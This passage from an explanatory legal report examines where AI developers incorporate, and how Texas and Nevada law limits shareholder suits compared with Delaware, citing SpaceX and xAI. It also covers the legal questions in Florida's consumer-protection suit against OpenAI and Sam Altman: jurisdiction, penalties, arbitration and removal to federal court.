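Bonta gives a different account in the California Department of Justice's statement, saying that "extensive negotiations" secured the proper use of charitable assets, priority for safety and OpenAI's commitment to stay. A headquarters in the state is easier to supervise. Delaware obtained nearly the same terms on governance without any promise about jobs, which suggests that Bonta didn't give up a particular safeguard to get such a promise. This evidence is limited because the two states negotiated at the same time, and Bonta might have held out for more if he had cared less about keeping the company.

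The promise to stay probably made it politically easier for Bonta to approve the deal, but there is little sign that it led him to treat OpenAI leniently afterward. He sued the company thirteen months later. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri also said OpenAI would keep engaging "constructively" with Bonta's office.

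### Has any AI developer left over state rules?

There is no clear case of a leading AI developer moving its headquarters because of a state's AI rules, though companies have warned that it could happen. In August 2024, OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener that SB 1047, Wiener's bill on the safety of large AI models, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that leaving would not help, because the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His veto message gave other reasons but mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He signed the less demanding SB 53 a year later, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all still have their headquarters in California.

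Elon Musk's companies left California over issues other than AI regulation. Tesla, which develops AI for driving, moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021, after Musk fought local officials over a pandemic shutdown of its factory. In July 2024, he announced that SpaceX and the social network X would move to Texas, citing a California law on schools and students' gender identity. SpaceX did not buy the AI developer xAI until 2026.

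Tesla's experience suggests that moving headquarters does little to shield a company from regulators in a state where it still has customers. In July 2022, after Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused it of misleading buyers about what its "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" software could do. An administrative judge agreed in December 2025, and Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot in its California marketing to avoid a suspension of its license to sell cars there. Tesla also still makes cars in Fremont, and it opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023.

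## What does a developer gain by incorporating in Texas or Nevada instead of Delaware?

A company that swaps a Delaware charter for one from Texas or Nevada makes it harder for shareholders to sue its directors and controlling owner. It gains almost no protection against attorneys general, customers or people its products have hurt. Changing charters is separate from moving offices and has a different effect. Tesla, for example, moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021 but kept its Delaware charter until June 2024.

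Incorporating in Texas or Nevada doesn't save much money either. Delaware caps its yearly franchise tax at $250,000 for the largest listed companies. States tax corporate income based on where a company does business, not where it is incorporated, so a Texas charter doesn't by itself give a company the benefit of the state's lack of a corporate income tax, which promoters of Texas often mention.

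### How a company changes states

To convert a Delaware company to a corporation in another state under Section 266 of the DGCL, the board adopts a resolution, the shareholders vote, and the company files a certificate with Delaware's Secretary of State. Approval takes a majority of all outstanding voting shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. After converting, the company keeps its contracts, debts and staff, but the new state's law governs its board. Until 2022 Delaware required every shareholder to agree to a conversion, so companies that wanted to leave usually merged into a shell corporation in another state instead.

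A majority vote is a weak check on reincorporation when one person holds most of the votes. Greg Maffei controlled the travel site Tripadvisor through a parent company, Liberty TripAdvisor. In 2023 both boards decided to reincorporate in Nevada, after management told them that directors and officers there might have "a higher level of protection against personal liability". Maffei's votes carried both proposals, although only 5.4 percent of Tripadvisor's minority shareholders and 30.4 percent of the parent's voted in favor.

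Two shareholders sued, and in February 2024 the Court of Chancery let their case proceed. It reasoned that the move gave Maffei and the directors a benefit that other shareholders did not share, so the defendants would have to prove that the move was entirely fair, which is Delaware's toughest standard of review. The judge said it would make Delaware law "piteously naive" to count only protection from existing claims as a benefit, as the defendants had argued.

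A year later, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Gregory B. Maffei v. Dennis Palkon* (2025). The justices thought that protection from unspecified future lawsuits was too speculative to count, and they applied the business judgment rule, the deference courts give to directors with no personal stake in a decision. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Business Judgment Rule to Clear Day Approval* advises companies to move on a "clear day". A judge may still demand proof of fairness if a company leaves to escape a pending or threatened suit.

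The lower court was more persuasive about what directors value, because companies pay large premiums to insure directors against suits that nobody has filed yet. But the Supreme Court's rule has a practical advantage. Without it, almost any controlled company that wanted to move to a more lenient state could expect to defend the decision at trial.

### Musk's companies leave Delaware

Elon Musk moved the social network X and the tunnel builder Boring Company from Delaware to Nevada in 2023. On 30 January 2024, Delaware's Court of Chancery canceled the pay package, then valued at about $56 billion, that Tesla had granted him in 2018. Within about two weeks, he also moved SpaceX to Texas and the brain-implant company Neuralink to Nevada (Fortune, *Why Elon Musk Moved SpaceX's Incorporation from Delaware to Texas*, 2024). Tesla's shareholders approved its move to Texas that June, with 63 percent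 in favor.

Musk had grounds for complaint. The shareholder who sued owned nine Tesla shares, according to Cape Gazette's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Chancery Court's Tesla decision* (2025), and Musk had met the financial targets in his pay package. Shareholders approved the package in 2018 and again in 2024, but the judge still refused to restore it and gave the plaintiff's lawyers $345 million. But she had found after a trial that Musk, with 21.9 percent of the stock, effectively controlled the negotiations over his own pay and could not show that the package was fair.

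The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025. It granted the plaintiff $1 in damages and replaced the lawyers' fee with one based on the hours they had worked (Bell, Kristy and Grasso, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*). It did not decide whether Musk had controlled the negotiations. The justices had "varying views" on liability and agreed only that canceling the award was the wrong remedy (O'Connell, 2025, *Current Month (December 2025)*). Musk got his pay, but it took almost two years, and by then both Tesla and SpaceX had left Delaware.

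xAI never had a Delaware charter. It started in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC, and gave up the status in May 2024, as CNBC reported the following year from Nevada records. OpenAI's lawyers were therefore out of date when they described xAI to Bonta as a public benefit corporation in 2025. Musk dropped his own company's public purpose three months before he sued OpenAI in federal court for abandoning its mission.

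xAI bought X in March 2025. On 31 January 2026 it agreed to merge with SpaceX, and SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) describes the buyer as a Texas corporation and xAI's parent as a Nevada one. The deal closed two days later and valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to InvestmentNews' *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing* (2026).

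Musk ran both SpaceX and xAI, so the state of incorporation mattered when SpaceX acquired xAI. Under Delaware law, a SpaceX shareholder who thought the company had overpaid could have demanded that Musk prove the price fair, unless independent directors or the other shareholders had properly approved it. Texas law presumes that the directors acted in good faith. *The SpaceX-xAI Merger* (D&O Diary, 2026) cites the routing of key approvals through Nevada entities as an example of how much the choice of law can matter.

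SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares to the public in June at $135 each, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The sale raised $75 billion and valued the company at about $1.77 trillion. Trading began on 12 June, so anyone who buys a stake in xAI now buys shares in SpaceX, a Texas corporation.

### What Texas and Nevada offer

Texas changed its corporate law in May 2025. The main statute, Senate Bill 29, presumes that directors of listed companies acted properly. To overcome that presumption, a shareholder must show, with specific facts, that a director committed fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing breach of the law, or acted beyond the company's powers. The statute also lets listed companies limit who may bring a *derivative suit*, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

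Nevada passed Assembly Bill 239 the same month. Hoggatt, Litowitz and colleagues compare the three states in *Is "DExit" real?* and consider Nevada's protection for directors and officers the broadest.

| Subject | Delaware | Texas | Nevada |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When directors owe damages | The charter can excuse carelessness but not disloyalty | Fraud, intentional misconduct, knowing breach of the law or acts beyond the company's powers | Fraud, intentional misconduct or knowing breach of the law |
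| Smallest stake for a derivative suit | One share | Whatever the company sets, up to 3% | One share |
| Arbitration of disputes inside the company | The company must leave a Delaware court open | No such rule | No such rule |
| Jury | None in the Court of Chancery | The company can rule it out | The company can rule it out |
| Specialist court | Court of Chancery | Business Court, since September 2024 | Business divisions of ordinary courts, since 2000 |

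Neither state has as much corporate precedent as Delaware. The Texas Business Court received 192 cases in its first year and issued 42 written opinions. The governor appoints its judges to two-year terms, compared with twelve years in Delaware, so a Texas judge who rules against one of the state's most prominent companies could soon need the governor to reappoint them. Nevada elects its business judges and would need a constitutional amendment to create a planned court with appointed judges.

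In Texas and Nevada, a director can be fairly sure that a suit will fail. Both states are usually promoted as offering certainty more generally, but even Tripadvisor's managers told their board that Nevada's courts were less predictable than Delaware's and might put off investors.

### The price of suing SpaceX

SpaceX adopted the highest ownership threshold Texas allows for derivative suits, 3 percent. At the offer price, that stake is some 393 million shares, worth approximately $53 billion, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*. The plaintiff who challenged Musk's pay at Tesla held nine shares. Tesla (2025) disclosed that it adopted the same 3 percent rule on 15 May 2025, so a plaintiff could no longer bring such a suit with a holding that small.

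New York's state and city comptrollers and the head of CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund, wrote to SpaceX before the offering that probably only Musk could meet the requirement. They may have exaggerated slightly, since shareholders can pool their stakes and Alphabet, an early investor, may still own enough. But a coalition with $53 billion in shares would have to include several of the world's largest fund managers, who seldom sue the companies they invest in. A federal district court has upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company.

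The 3 percent rule also covers shareholder proposals. The proposer must have held the stake for six months and solicit holders of at least 67 percent of the voting power. Musk has more than half of the votes, so nobody can reach 67 percent without soliciting him.

### Where a SpaceX shareholder can sue

The 3 percent rule doesn't stop a shareholder from suing over her own losses, for example because SpaceX misled her when she bought. For these claims, as well as derivative ones, SpaceX's bylaws set out a chain of forums:

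1. The Texas Business Court in Houston hears all disputes between shareholders and the company, its directors or its controlling owner, including claims under federal securities law.
2. If a court finally rules that the Business Court can't take a claim, the claim goes to private arbitration.
3. If a court finally rules that SpaceX can't force the claim into arbitration, it goes to the federal court in Houston.
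4. If that court has no jurisdiction, the claim goes to the ordinary state courts of Harris County, which includes Houston.

Shareholders waive a jury throughout, and they can't bring a class action at any stage.

The order makes sense because a federal statute, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, lets only federal courts hear most securities fraud claims. SpaceX maintains that shareholders can waive that rule but concedes that its position is untested. Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, calls the scheme "an elaborately engineered class-action waiver" in Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). He argues that SpaceX expects the Business Court to turn fraud claims away. The claims would then go to arbitration, where federal law strongly favors enforcing a ban on class actions.

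The ban on class actions matters because most shareholders lose too little to sue alone. If a false statement costs someone with 50 shares $20 a share, her $1,000 loss is far less than the cost of a single expert witness. A class action spreads the expense over thousands of people. Under SpaceX's bylaws, if more than three similar claims reach arbitration within three years, all but the first must wait. The company and the shareholders who brought them then split the arbitrators' fees equally, though a shareholder who wins on every claim gets her share back.

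Deminor's *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* objects that a shareholder with a fraud claim must first litigate, and lose, a question about jurisdiction whose answer everybody knows. Deminor funds shareholder lawsuits, so it has a business reason to dislike SpaceX's bylaws, but this extra step would still delay claims. Manesh points out that the bylaws provide for a court to review an arbitration award as fully as it would a Texas judgment, so a critic in Fortune (2026) overstated the problem by saying that arbitration does away with appeals.

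It is unclear whether courts will enforce all this. Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog by lawyers who draft arbitration clauses for companies, considers it unsettled whether a ban on class actions holds up outside arbitration, as in the Business Court. Manesh also sees a drawback for SpaceX. A class settlement ends all the claims over one event, but an arbitration award binds only the shareholder who brought the claim, so the company may have to fight the same case repeatedly.

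Some of SpaceX's unusual terms did not need a Texas charter. Musk controls the company through shares with ten votes each, which Delaware also allows, as Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta shows. Herbst-Bayliss (2026) reported for Reuters that SpaceX also told investors Texas's anti-takeover law could deter hostile bids. That law adds little protection, because no bidder can win without Musk's votes. The terms Delaware would have refused are the 3 percent threshold and the arbitration clause.

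### Delaware's response

Delaware loosened its own corporate law in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21. A shareholder with less than a third of the votes no longer counts as controlling a company, however much influence he has. Under that rule, the Court of Chancery could not have reviewed Musk's pay as a deal with a controlling shareholder, because he held 21.9 percent of Tesla. The law also protects most deals with a controlling shareholder if either an independent committee or the other shareholders approve them, and it narrowed shareholders' access to company records.

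Shareholders in two cases argued that the law took away the Court of Chancery's power to do justice between the parties, which the state constitution guarantees, and wrongly applied the new rules to past conduct. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* in early 2026.

But Delaware also amended its corporate statute in 2025 to require companies to leave at least one Delaware court open for internal disputes, which blocks a SpaceX-style arbitration clause for claims about directors' duties. That September, by contrast, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share offerings, announced that such clauses would no longer hold up a company's listing.

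### How many companies have left?

Few companies have left Delaware, but some are very large. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts listed companies worth at least $250 million. Between January 2024 and July 2026, 33 of them gave up a Delaware charter, mostly for Nevada or Texas, and five acquired one. The United States has about 3,600 listed companies of that size, so fewer than one in a hundred left. Twelve of the 33 left in the first half of 2026, including Dell, which makes servers for AI data centers, and the software company Datadog.

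Most companies going public in the US still choose Delaware. Its share of initial public offerings rose from 77 percent in 2025 to 87 percent in the first half of 2026, including that of the AI chipmaker Cerebras. Measured by market value, however, Delaware's share was only 7 percent, because SpaceX, a Texas company, was worth many times as much as all the other newly public companies combined.

The 7 percent figure is low mainly because of SpaceX's size. Anthropic registered its shares in October 2026 as a Delaware PBC and listed in November at a value of about $1.4 trillion. By rough arithmetic, adding Anthropic to the first-half figures raises Delaware's share by value to about 46 percent.

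In June, shareholder advocates urged Anthropic and OpenAI to stay in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026). One of them, Kyle Seeley of New York State's pension fund, argued that avoiding Texas would settle many investor concerns about the two companies' offerings. OpenAI filed for its offering that month and still has its Delaware charter.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in many AI companies, moved its charter to Nevada in July 2025 and encouraged the companies it funds to do the same. According to Hoggatt and colleagues, Meta was reportedly considering leaving Delaware that year, but it was still a Delaware corporation in 2026.

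### Is this a race to the bottom?

Lawyers have argued for half a century over competition among states for corporate charters. William Cary, a former SEC chairman, framed the debate in 1974. He thought Delaware had won its lead by pleasing managers, because managers decide where a company incorporates, and that other states would have to match it or lose business. He proposed federal minimum standards.

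Ralph Winter, a Yale law professor and later a federal judge, replied in 1977 that Cary had ignored the stock market. If a state's law lets managers cheat shareholders, investors will pay less for shares in companies chartered there. Those companies then raise money on worse terms, and a rival can buy them cheaply and replace the managers. Competition should therefore push states toward laws that investors like.

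In a 1985 study of companies that had changed their state of incorporation, Roberta Romano, also of Yale, found no sign that share prices fell on the news, as Cary's theory implied they would. She added that Delaware's dependence on charter fees helps investors, because it gives the state a reason to protect its reputation. But companies often move as part of a larger plan, such as a series of acquisitions, so investors may have been reacting to the plan rather than to the move.

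SpaceX's share sale gives some support to both sides. The company described the restrictions at length in its prospectus, and investors still paid $75 billion for the shares. In *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026), the law professor Carliss Chatman accepts that the pension funds' objections are serious but argues that Texas offers a legitimate alternative model, in which companies disclose their terms and investors decide whether to buy. No one knows, though, how much investors would have paid for the shares with Delaware's protections. Winter's second safeguard, the hostile takeover, can't work against a founder with a majority of the votes.

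Many buyers also have little choice. Index funds buy every company in a stock index, so if SpaceX joins the major indexes, a pension fund that objects to its bylaws will probably own shares in it anyway. Chatman considers this the pension funds' strongest argument.

Shareholder votes suggest that Cary's worry applies to some companies much more than others. At the homebuilder Dream Finders Homes, the largest shareholder had 84 percent of the votes and the move to Texas got 86 percent, so if he voted all his shares in favor, only about one in eight of the other votes supported it. At Datadog, where the largest holder had 17 percent of the votes, the move to Nevada passed with 57 percent. Shareholders of the electric aircraft developer Archer Aviation rejected a move to Texas in June 2026, with only 31 percent in favor. Investors can evidently protect themselves when their votes decide the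 matter, but at most of the leading AI developers, founders or other insiders have the deciding votes.

### Does a new charter weaken safety oversight?

Incorporating in Texas or Nevada instead of Delaware hardly changes a developer's obligations to people outside the company, because consumer and safety laws apply regardless of where a company is chartered. xAI's Nevada charter gave it no defense when California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in January 2026 over sexualized images that people had made with its Grok chatbot.

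Shareholders lose several ways to press directors about safety. The most direct is a suit like the one over Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream, which accuses directors of making no effort to monitor a critical risk. According to The D&O Diary, Texas has not adopted Delaware's duty to monitor in identical form, though directors there should still set up reasonable systems to track the business's central risks. At SpaceX the difference hardly matters, because shareholders need at least $53 billion of stock to bring the claim. If xAI's models caused a disaster that the board had made no attempt to foresee, its shareholders would probably have no practical way to hold the directors responsible for the company's losses.

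Shareholders also have less access to company records in Texas. They can ask for records if they have owned shares for at least six months or hold 5 percent, but they can't get e-mails or text messages unless the message carried out a corporate decision. Since Delaware passed Senate Bill 21 in 2025, its shareholders have had only somewhat more access, so a developer gains less from the Texas limits than it would have before.

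Shareholder proposals are a less obvious loss. Activists have used them at Alphabet, Meta and other companies to ask for reports on the risks of AI. The proposals nearly always fail at companies whose founders control the vote, but they force the board to answer in public. Federal rules have traditionally let anyone who has held at least $2,000 of stock for three years submit one. At SpaceX, a shareholder needs $53 billion of stock to do so.

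These tools were never strong. Directors rarely lose oversight suits in Delaware, and Musk could outvote any proposal wherever SpaceX had its charter. Giving up a public benefit purpose, as xAI did in 2024, arguably matters as much as the choice of state, because directors of an ordinary corporation have less legal protection if they put safety ahead of profit. Delaware now lets a public benefit corporation drop its purpose by majority vote, so a company could do this without leaving the state.

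Anthropic's founders have enough votes to approve a move to Texas by themselves, unless the charter gives another class of stock a separate vote. In Delaware, a shareholder needs only one share to bring an ordinary derivative suit against the directors. Under a 3 percent ownership rule, bringing one would require holding about $42 billion of stock at the offer price.

OpenAI is the only leading developer whose move to another state could reduce a public official's power. If the OpenAI Foundation became a Texas nonprofit, Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, would lose her main basis for supervising it, and Texas's attorney general would gain it. Jennings could ask a court to stop the move first. *Maffei* would not help OpenAI much, because it concerned shareholders' rights and a charity has no shareholders. The Foundation also could not claim to be leaving on a "clear day", because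 a Delaware subpoena has been outstanding since November.

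## When can a state where only users live take a developer to court?

Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI depends on the company's dealings with people in Florida, because OpenAI is neither incorporated nor headquartered there. Under the due process clause of the US Constitution, a court can rule against an out-of-state defendant only if the defendant has enough ties to the state. A developer that sells subscriptions in a state will usually have enough ties, at least for harm to people there.

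### Where a company is at home

A court with *general jurisdiction* over a company can hear any claim against it, wherever the events took place. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court limited this power, except in unusual cases, to the states where a company is at home, meaning where it is incorporated and where it has its principal place of business. OpenAI is at home in Delaware and California. An individual is at home where he lives, which for Sam Altman is California.

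Any other state must rely on *specific jurisdiction*. The company must have deliberately sought business in the state, the claim must "arise out of or relate to" that business, and hearing the case there must be fair. A company that Florida says is worth more than $850 billion would struggle to show that defending itself there is an unfair burden.

Specific jurisdiction covers only claims connected with the state. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), 678 people sued a drug company in California, where only 86 of them lived. The Supreme Court ruled that California's courts could not hear the claims of the others, who had bought and taken the drug elsewhere, even though the Californians made the same claims.

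This limit affects Florida because its complaint relies partly on people from elsewhere, such as Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself, and Allan Brooks, a Canadian. Their conversations with ChatGPT may be good evidence of what OpenAI knew, but Florida would have a hard time collecting a penalty for them.

### Do online subscribers count as a tie?

*Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) concerned a Montana woman who died when a tire on her Ford Explorer failed and a man who was hurt in another Ford in Minnesota. Ford had designed both cars in Michigan and first sold them in other states, and later owners brought them to Montana and Minnesota. Ford argued that nothing it did in either state had caused the accidents. The Supreme Court ruled against it without dissent because the claims related to Ford's business in both states, where it had advertised,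 sold and repaired the same models for years.

ChatGPT links OpenAI to Florida more strongly than the cars linked their maker to Montana. OpenAI itself supplies the service to each user in Florida and takes payment from subscribers there. If a Florida teenager comes to harm after months of conversations at home, she will have received the service directly from the company, not through a series of previous owners.

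The law is less clear when a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download. Suppose a Florida startup builds a companion app on such a model and the app harms a child. Florida's courts clearly have power over the startup, but they may not have power over the developer. Ford lost because it had done so much business in Montana and Minnesota, while the developer may have no customers in Florida and may never have advertised there.

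The justices added in *Ford* that "we do not here consider internet transactions". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, considered one in *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025). Brandon Briskin, a Californian, used his phone to buy sportswear from a store that took payments through Shopify, a Canadian company. He alleged that Shopify had secretly put tracking software on the phone and used the data to build a profile of him. Shopify argued that it had not targeted California because it treated shoppers the same everywhere. The court ruled 10–1 that Briskin could sue in California, because he alleged that Shopify knew his phone was there when it installed the software.

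Like Shopify, a chatbot company collects what its users type and can usually tell roughly where they are. Florida alleges that OpenAI starts collecting personal data as soon as someone begins a conversation, and that it has gathered location data from children under 13. In California, those allegations would probably be enough for a court to hear a privacy claim. Florida is in a different federal circuit, so its judges may follow *Briskin* but don't have to. The dissenting judge in *Briskin* objected that a company could now be sued wherever its customers took their devices. That is a reasonable concern for a small website, but a weak objection when a company has paying subscribers in all fifty states.

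*Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway* (2023) offers a way around these limits. Robert Mallory, a Virginian, blamed his cancer on chemicals he had handled while working for the railroad in Ohio and Virginia. He sued in Pennsylvania, where the company had registered to do business. Pennsylvania law treats registration as consent to general jurisdiction, and the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this does not violate due process. Justice Samuel Alito, whose vote the majority needed, thought the law might still violate the dormant commerce clause.

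Under *Mallory*, if OpenAI registered to do business in Pennsylvania, a Georgian could sue it in Philadelphia over harm in Georgia. A company must register if it opens an office in the state, but normally not if it only sells subscriptions online. Few other states treat registration as consent to such suits, and the federal appeals court for Florida held in 2018 that Florida does not. *Mallory* is therefore mainly useful to private plaintiffs looking for a better court. An attorney general who sues over harm to residents of his own state rarely needs it.

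### Why did Florida name Sam Altman?

Florida alleges that ChatGPT has thousands of users in Highlands County, where the state filed its suit, and tens of thousands across Florida who are under 13. Its case for jurisdiction is strongest against OpenAI OpCo, the subsidiary that manages ChatGPT subscriptions, and weakest against OpenAI Global, about which the Florida Attorney General alleges little more than that it is OpCo's direct parent and benefits from its work. Courts don't usually treat a subsidiary's dealings as its parent's just because the parent owns it. If OpenAI disputes these allegations with sworn statements, Florida will have to produce evidence of its own.

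Altman is a defendant on nine of the ten counts, all except fraudulent misrepresentation. An officer can be liable for his company's wrongs if he takes part in or directs them, but not just because of his title. The complaint therefore alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. It also alleges that in early 2024 OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google release by a day, tested the model for one week instead of several months, and went ahead after Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

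Other passages describe Altman's alleged dishonesty toward OpenAI's board, which fired him in November 2023 and took him back within days. Many of these passages come from press reports, and a judge may find they have little to do with consumers in Florida. The GPT-4o allegations matter more because they connect a decision by Altman to a product that Floridians used.

Florida may struggle to keep Altman in the case even if all this is true. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), a clerk who was raped at a Florida convenience store sued the chain's chief executive, who worked in Texas, for failing to protect employees. The Florida Supreme Court held that his work there for the company did not give Florida's courts power over him personally. Altman can make the same argument about decisions he made in San Francisco.

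The Florida court made an exception for officers who commit fraud or other intentional misconduct. Florida accuses Altman of "reckless and willful" conduct, which seems meant to fit the exception, but its fraud count does not name him. The deceptive practices count does, and it is probably the state's best way to keep him in the case. Keeping him in would also help the state because a chief executive who faces personal penalties has more reason to want a settlement.

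### Deceptive practices and nuisance

Every state has a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices, and states usually rely on these statutes when they sue technology companies. In Florida, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. A practice is unfair if it offends established public policy and is unethical or substantially harmful to consumers.

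Florida's deception claim compares OpenAI's advertising with ChatGPT's record. OpenAI told parents that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and its advertisements showed the chatbot helping to run a 2,000-acre farm. Florida says these advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. It cites an international study by broadcasters in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45 percent of the time. OpenAI can answer that the study covered several companies' chatbots, and that ChatGPT has long displayed a warning under the text box that it can make mistakes. The claim about teenagers is probably more dangerous for the company, because a parent wouldn't learn from a general warning about errors that a chatbot might discuss methods of suicide.

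Public nuisance, an older tool, covers harm to the public as a whole. Florida defines it as any "annoyance to the community or harm to public health". A court can order the defendant to abate the nuisance, which means ending it and often paying to repair the damage. States used the theory against tobacco and opioid companies and won very large settlements, but some judges think this use stretches the law too far. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it did not think nuisance law covered making and selling a lawful product. OpenAI will presumably make the same argument about ChatGPT.

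### How large could the penalties be?

Florida's statute allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation counts as willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total penalty so depends mostly on how the court counts violations. The calculations below take the complaint's "tens of thousands" of children as 20,000 and its "millions" of users as two million.

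| One violation for each | Violations | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of misleading claim or omission that Florida lists | 5 | $50,000 |
| Florida user under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Florida user | 2,000,000 | $20 billion |

A judge is very unlikely to impose the largest of these sums, and the Constitution's ban on excessive fines would give OpenAI strong grounds to appeal it. The smallest would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The middle one is realistic if Florida proves that OpenAI knew young children were using ChatGPT and collected their data without a parent's consent. Florida also wants damages, including punitive damages, which have no fixed amount per violation.

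### OpenAI's defense

Florida's complaint against OpenAI describes two violent crimes whose alleged perpetrators had reportedly consulted ChatGPT. One was the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, over which Attorney General James Uthmeier had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April. When the state sued, OpenAI called ChatGPT a "general-purpose tool" that hundreds of millions of people use legitimately each day. *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* (Fischer, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said its models had repeatedly encouraged both men to seek help and that it had cooperated with the police.

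OpenAI has given a fuller defense in private suits over the same shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its arguments that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal misuses factual information, and that ChatGPT can't be a defective product because it isn't a product. OpenAI also invokes the First Amendment, which a victim's widow says cannot shield its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

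Judges have only begun to rule on these arguments. In May 2025, a federal judge in Orlando let a mother sue Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

If other judges disagree with her, Florida's two product liability counts could fail and its deception counts could survive. The deception counts don't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product, and the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. A claim that OpenAI lied to parents is therefore more likely to survive than a claim that ChatGPT gave a user the wrong answer.

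### Do the terms of service bind the state?

OpenAI's terms send most disputes with American consumers to private arbitration and the rest to courts in San Francisco. Terms like these can prevent a Florida customer from suing in Florida, but they do not normally prevent the state itself from suing there.

The leading case is *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002). Waffle House fired Eric Baker, a grill operator in South Carolina, after he had a seizure at work. He had agreed in his job application to arbitrate any dispute with the company. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, sued Waffle House in its own name and asked for money for Baker. The Supreme Court allowed the suit 6–3, reasoning that "a contract cannot bind a nonparty" and that the agency had never agreed to arbitrate.

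State courts have applied the same reasoning to suits by state officials. When California's attorney general and labor commissioner sued Uber and Lyft over drivers' pay, the companies argued that the state was really pursuing the drivers' own claims, which the drivers had agreed to arbitrate. A California appeals court rejected this argument in 2023, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Although the money would have gone to the drivers, a state that sues to enforce its own statute also wants to deter other companies, and a driver cannot sign that interest away.

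If a customer has already settled with the company, the state may not be able to recover the same money for her again. A state agency that buys ChatGPT licenses would probably have to follow the dispute clause in its own contract. In *Viking River Cruises v. Moriana* (2022), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration agreement against a worker who was suing partly on California's behalf, so a state that leaves enforcement to private citizens can lose some of its protection from arbitration agreements.

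In one count of its suit against OpenAI, Florida alleges that the company's terms are unconscionable, partly because children have no realistic chance to bargain over them.

### State court or federal court?

A defendant can *remove* a case (move it from state to federal court) if the federal court could have heard it in the first place. OpenAI did this on 2 July 2026. It had reasons to prefer federal court, since Florida elects its circuit judges, the court the state chose would draw its jury from Highlands County, and Florida's appeals courts would have the last word on what the state's statutes mean.

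Because Florida is a state, OpenAI could not use the usual route into federal court for disputes between citizens of different states. Congress widened that route in 2005 for class actions and for "mass actions" with claims by 100 or more people. When Mississippi sued the makers of LCD screens for fixing prices, the companies argued that the suit was a mass action because the state sought compensation for thousands of residents. In *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the 100 people had to be actual plaintiffs and Mississippi was the only one. This ruling is the main reason a state suing for its residents can usually stay in its own courts.

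OpenAI argued instead that the case arose under federal law. Florida had disclaimed all federal claims, but one of its counts borrows the rules of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal statute that requires parental consent before websites collect data from children under 13. OpenAI argued that applying COPPA to AI raised a new question of federal law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT as...*. Florida called the removal "preposterous" and on 10 July asked the federal court to send the case back to state court.

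The case had gone to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). She returned it to state court in September, finding that a state consumer claim based on a breach of federal law did not give her jurisdiction, and that COPPA did not displace state law so completely as to make the claim federal (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Her ruling fits *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986), in which the Supreme Court kept in state court a negligence claim that relied on federal drug-labeling rules. Federal law generally bars an appeal from an order like hers, so OpenAI gained little more than a delay of about ten weeks.

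Florida had learned to avoid federal claims from an earlier COPPA suit against Meta. The California federal judge in that case ruled that such claims generally belong where the defendant is located, so Florida could not move its claim to Florida for trial. Florida had pointed out that one Meta subsidiary was incorporated in the state, but this did not persuade the judge (Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*). Using COPPA only as a standard for its own consumer law let Florida apply much of the statute's substance and choose the court.

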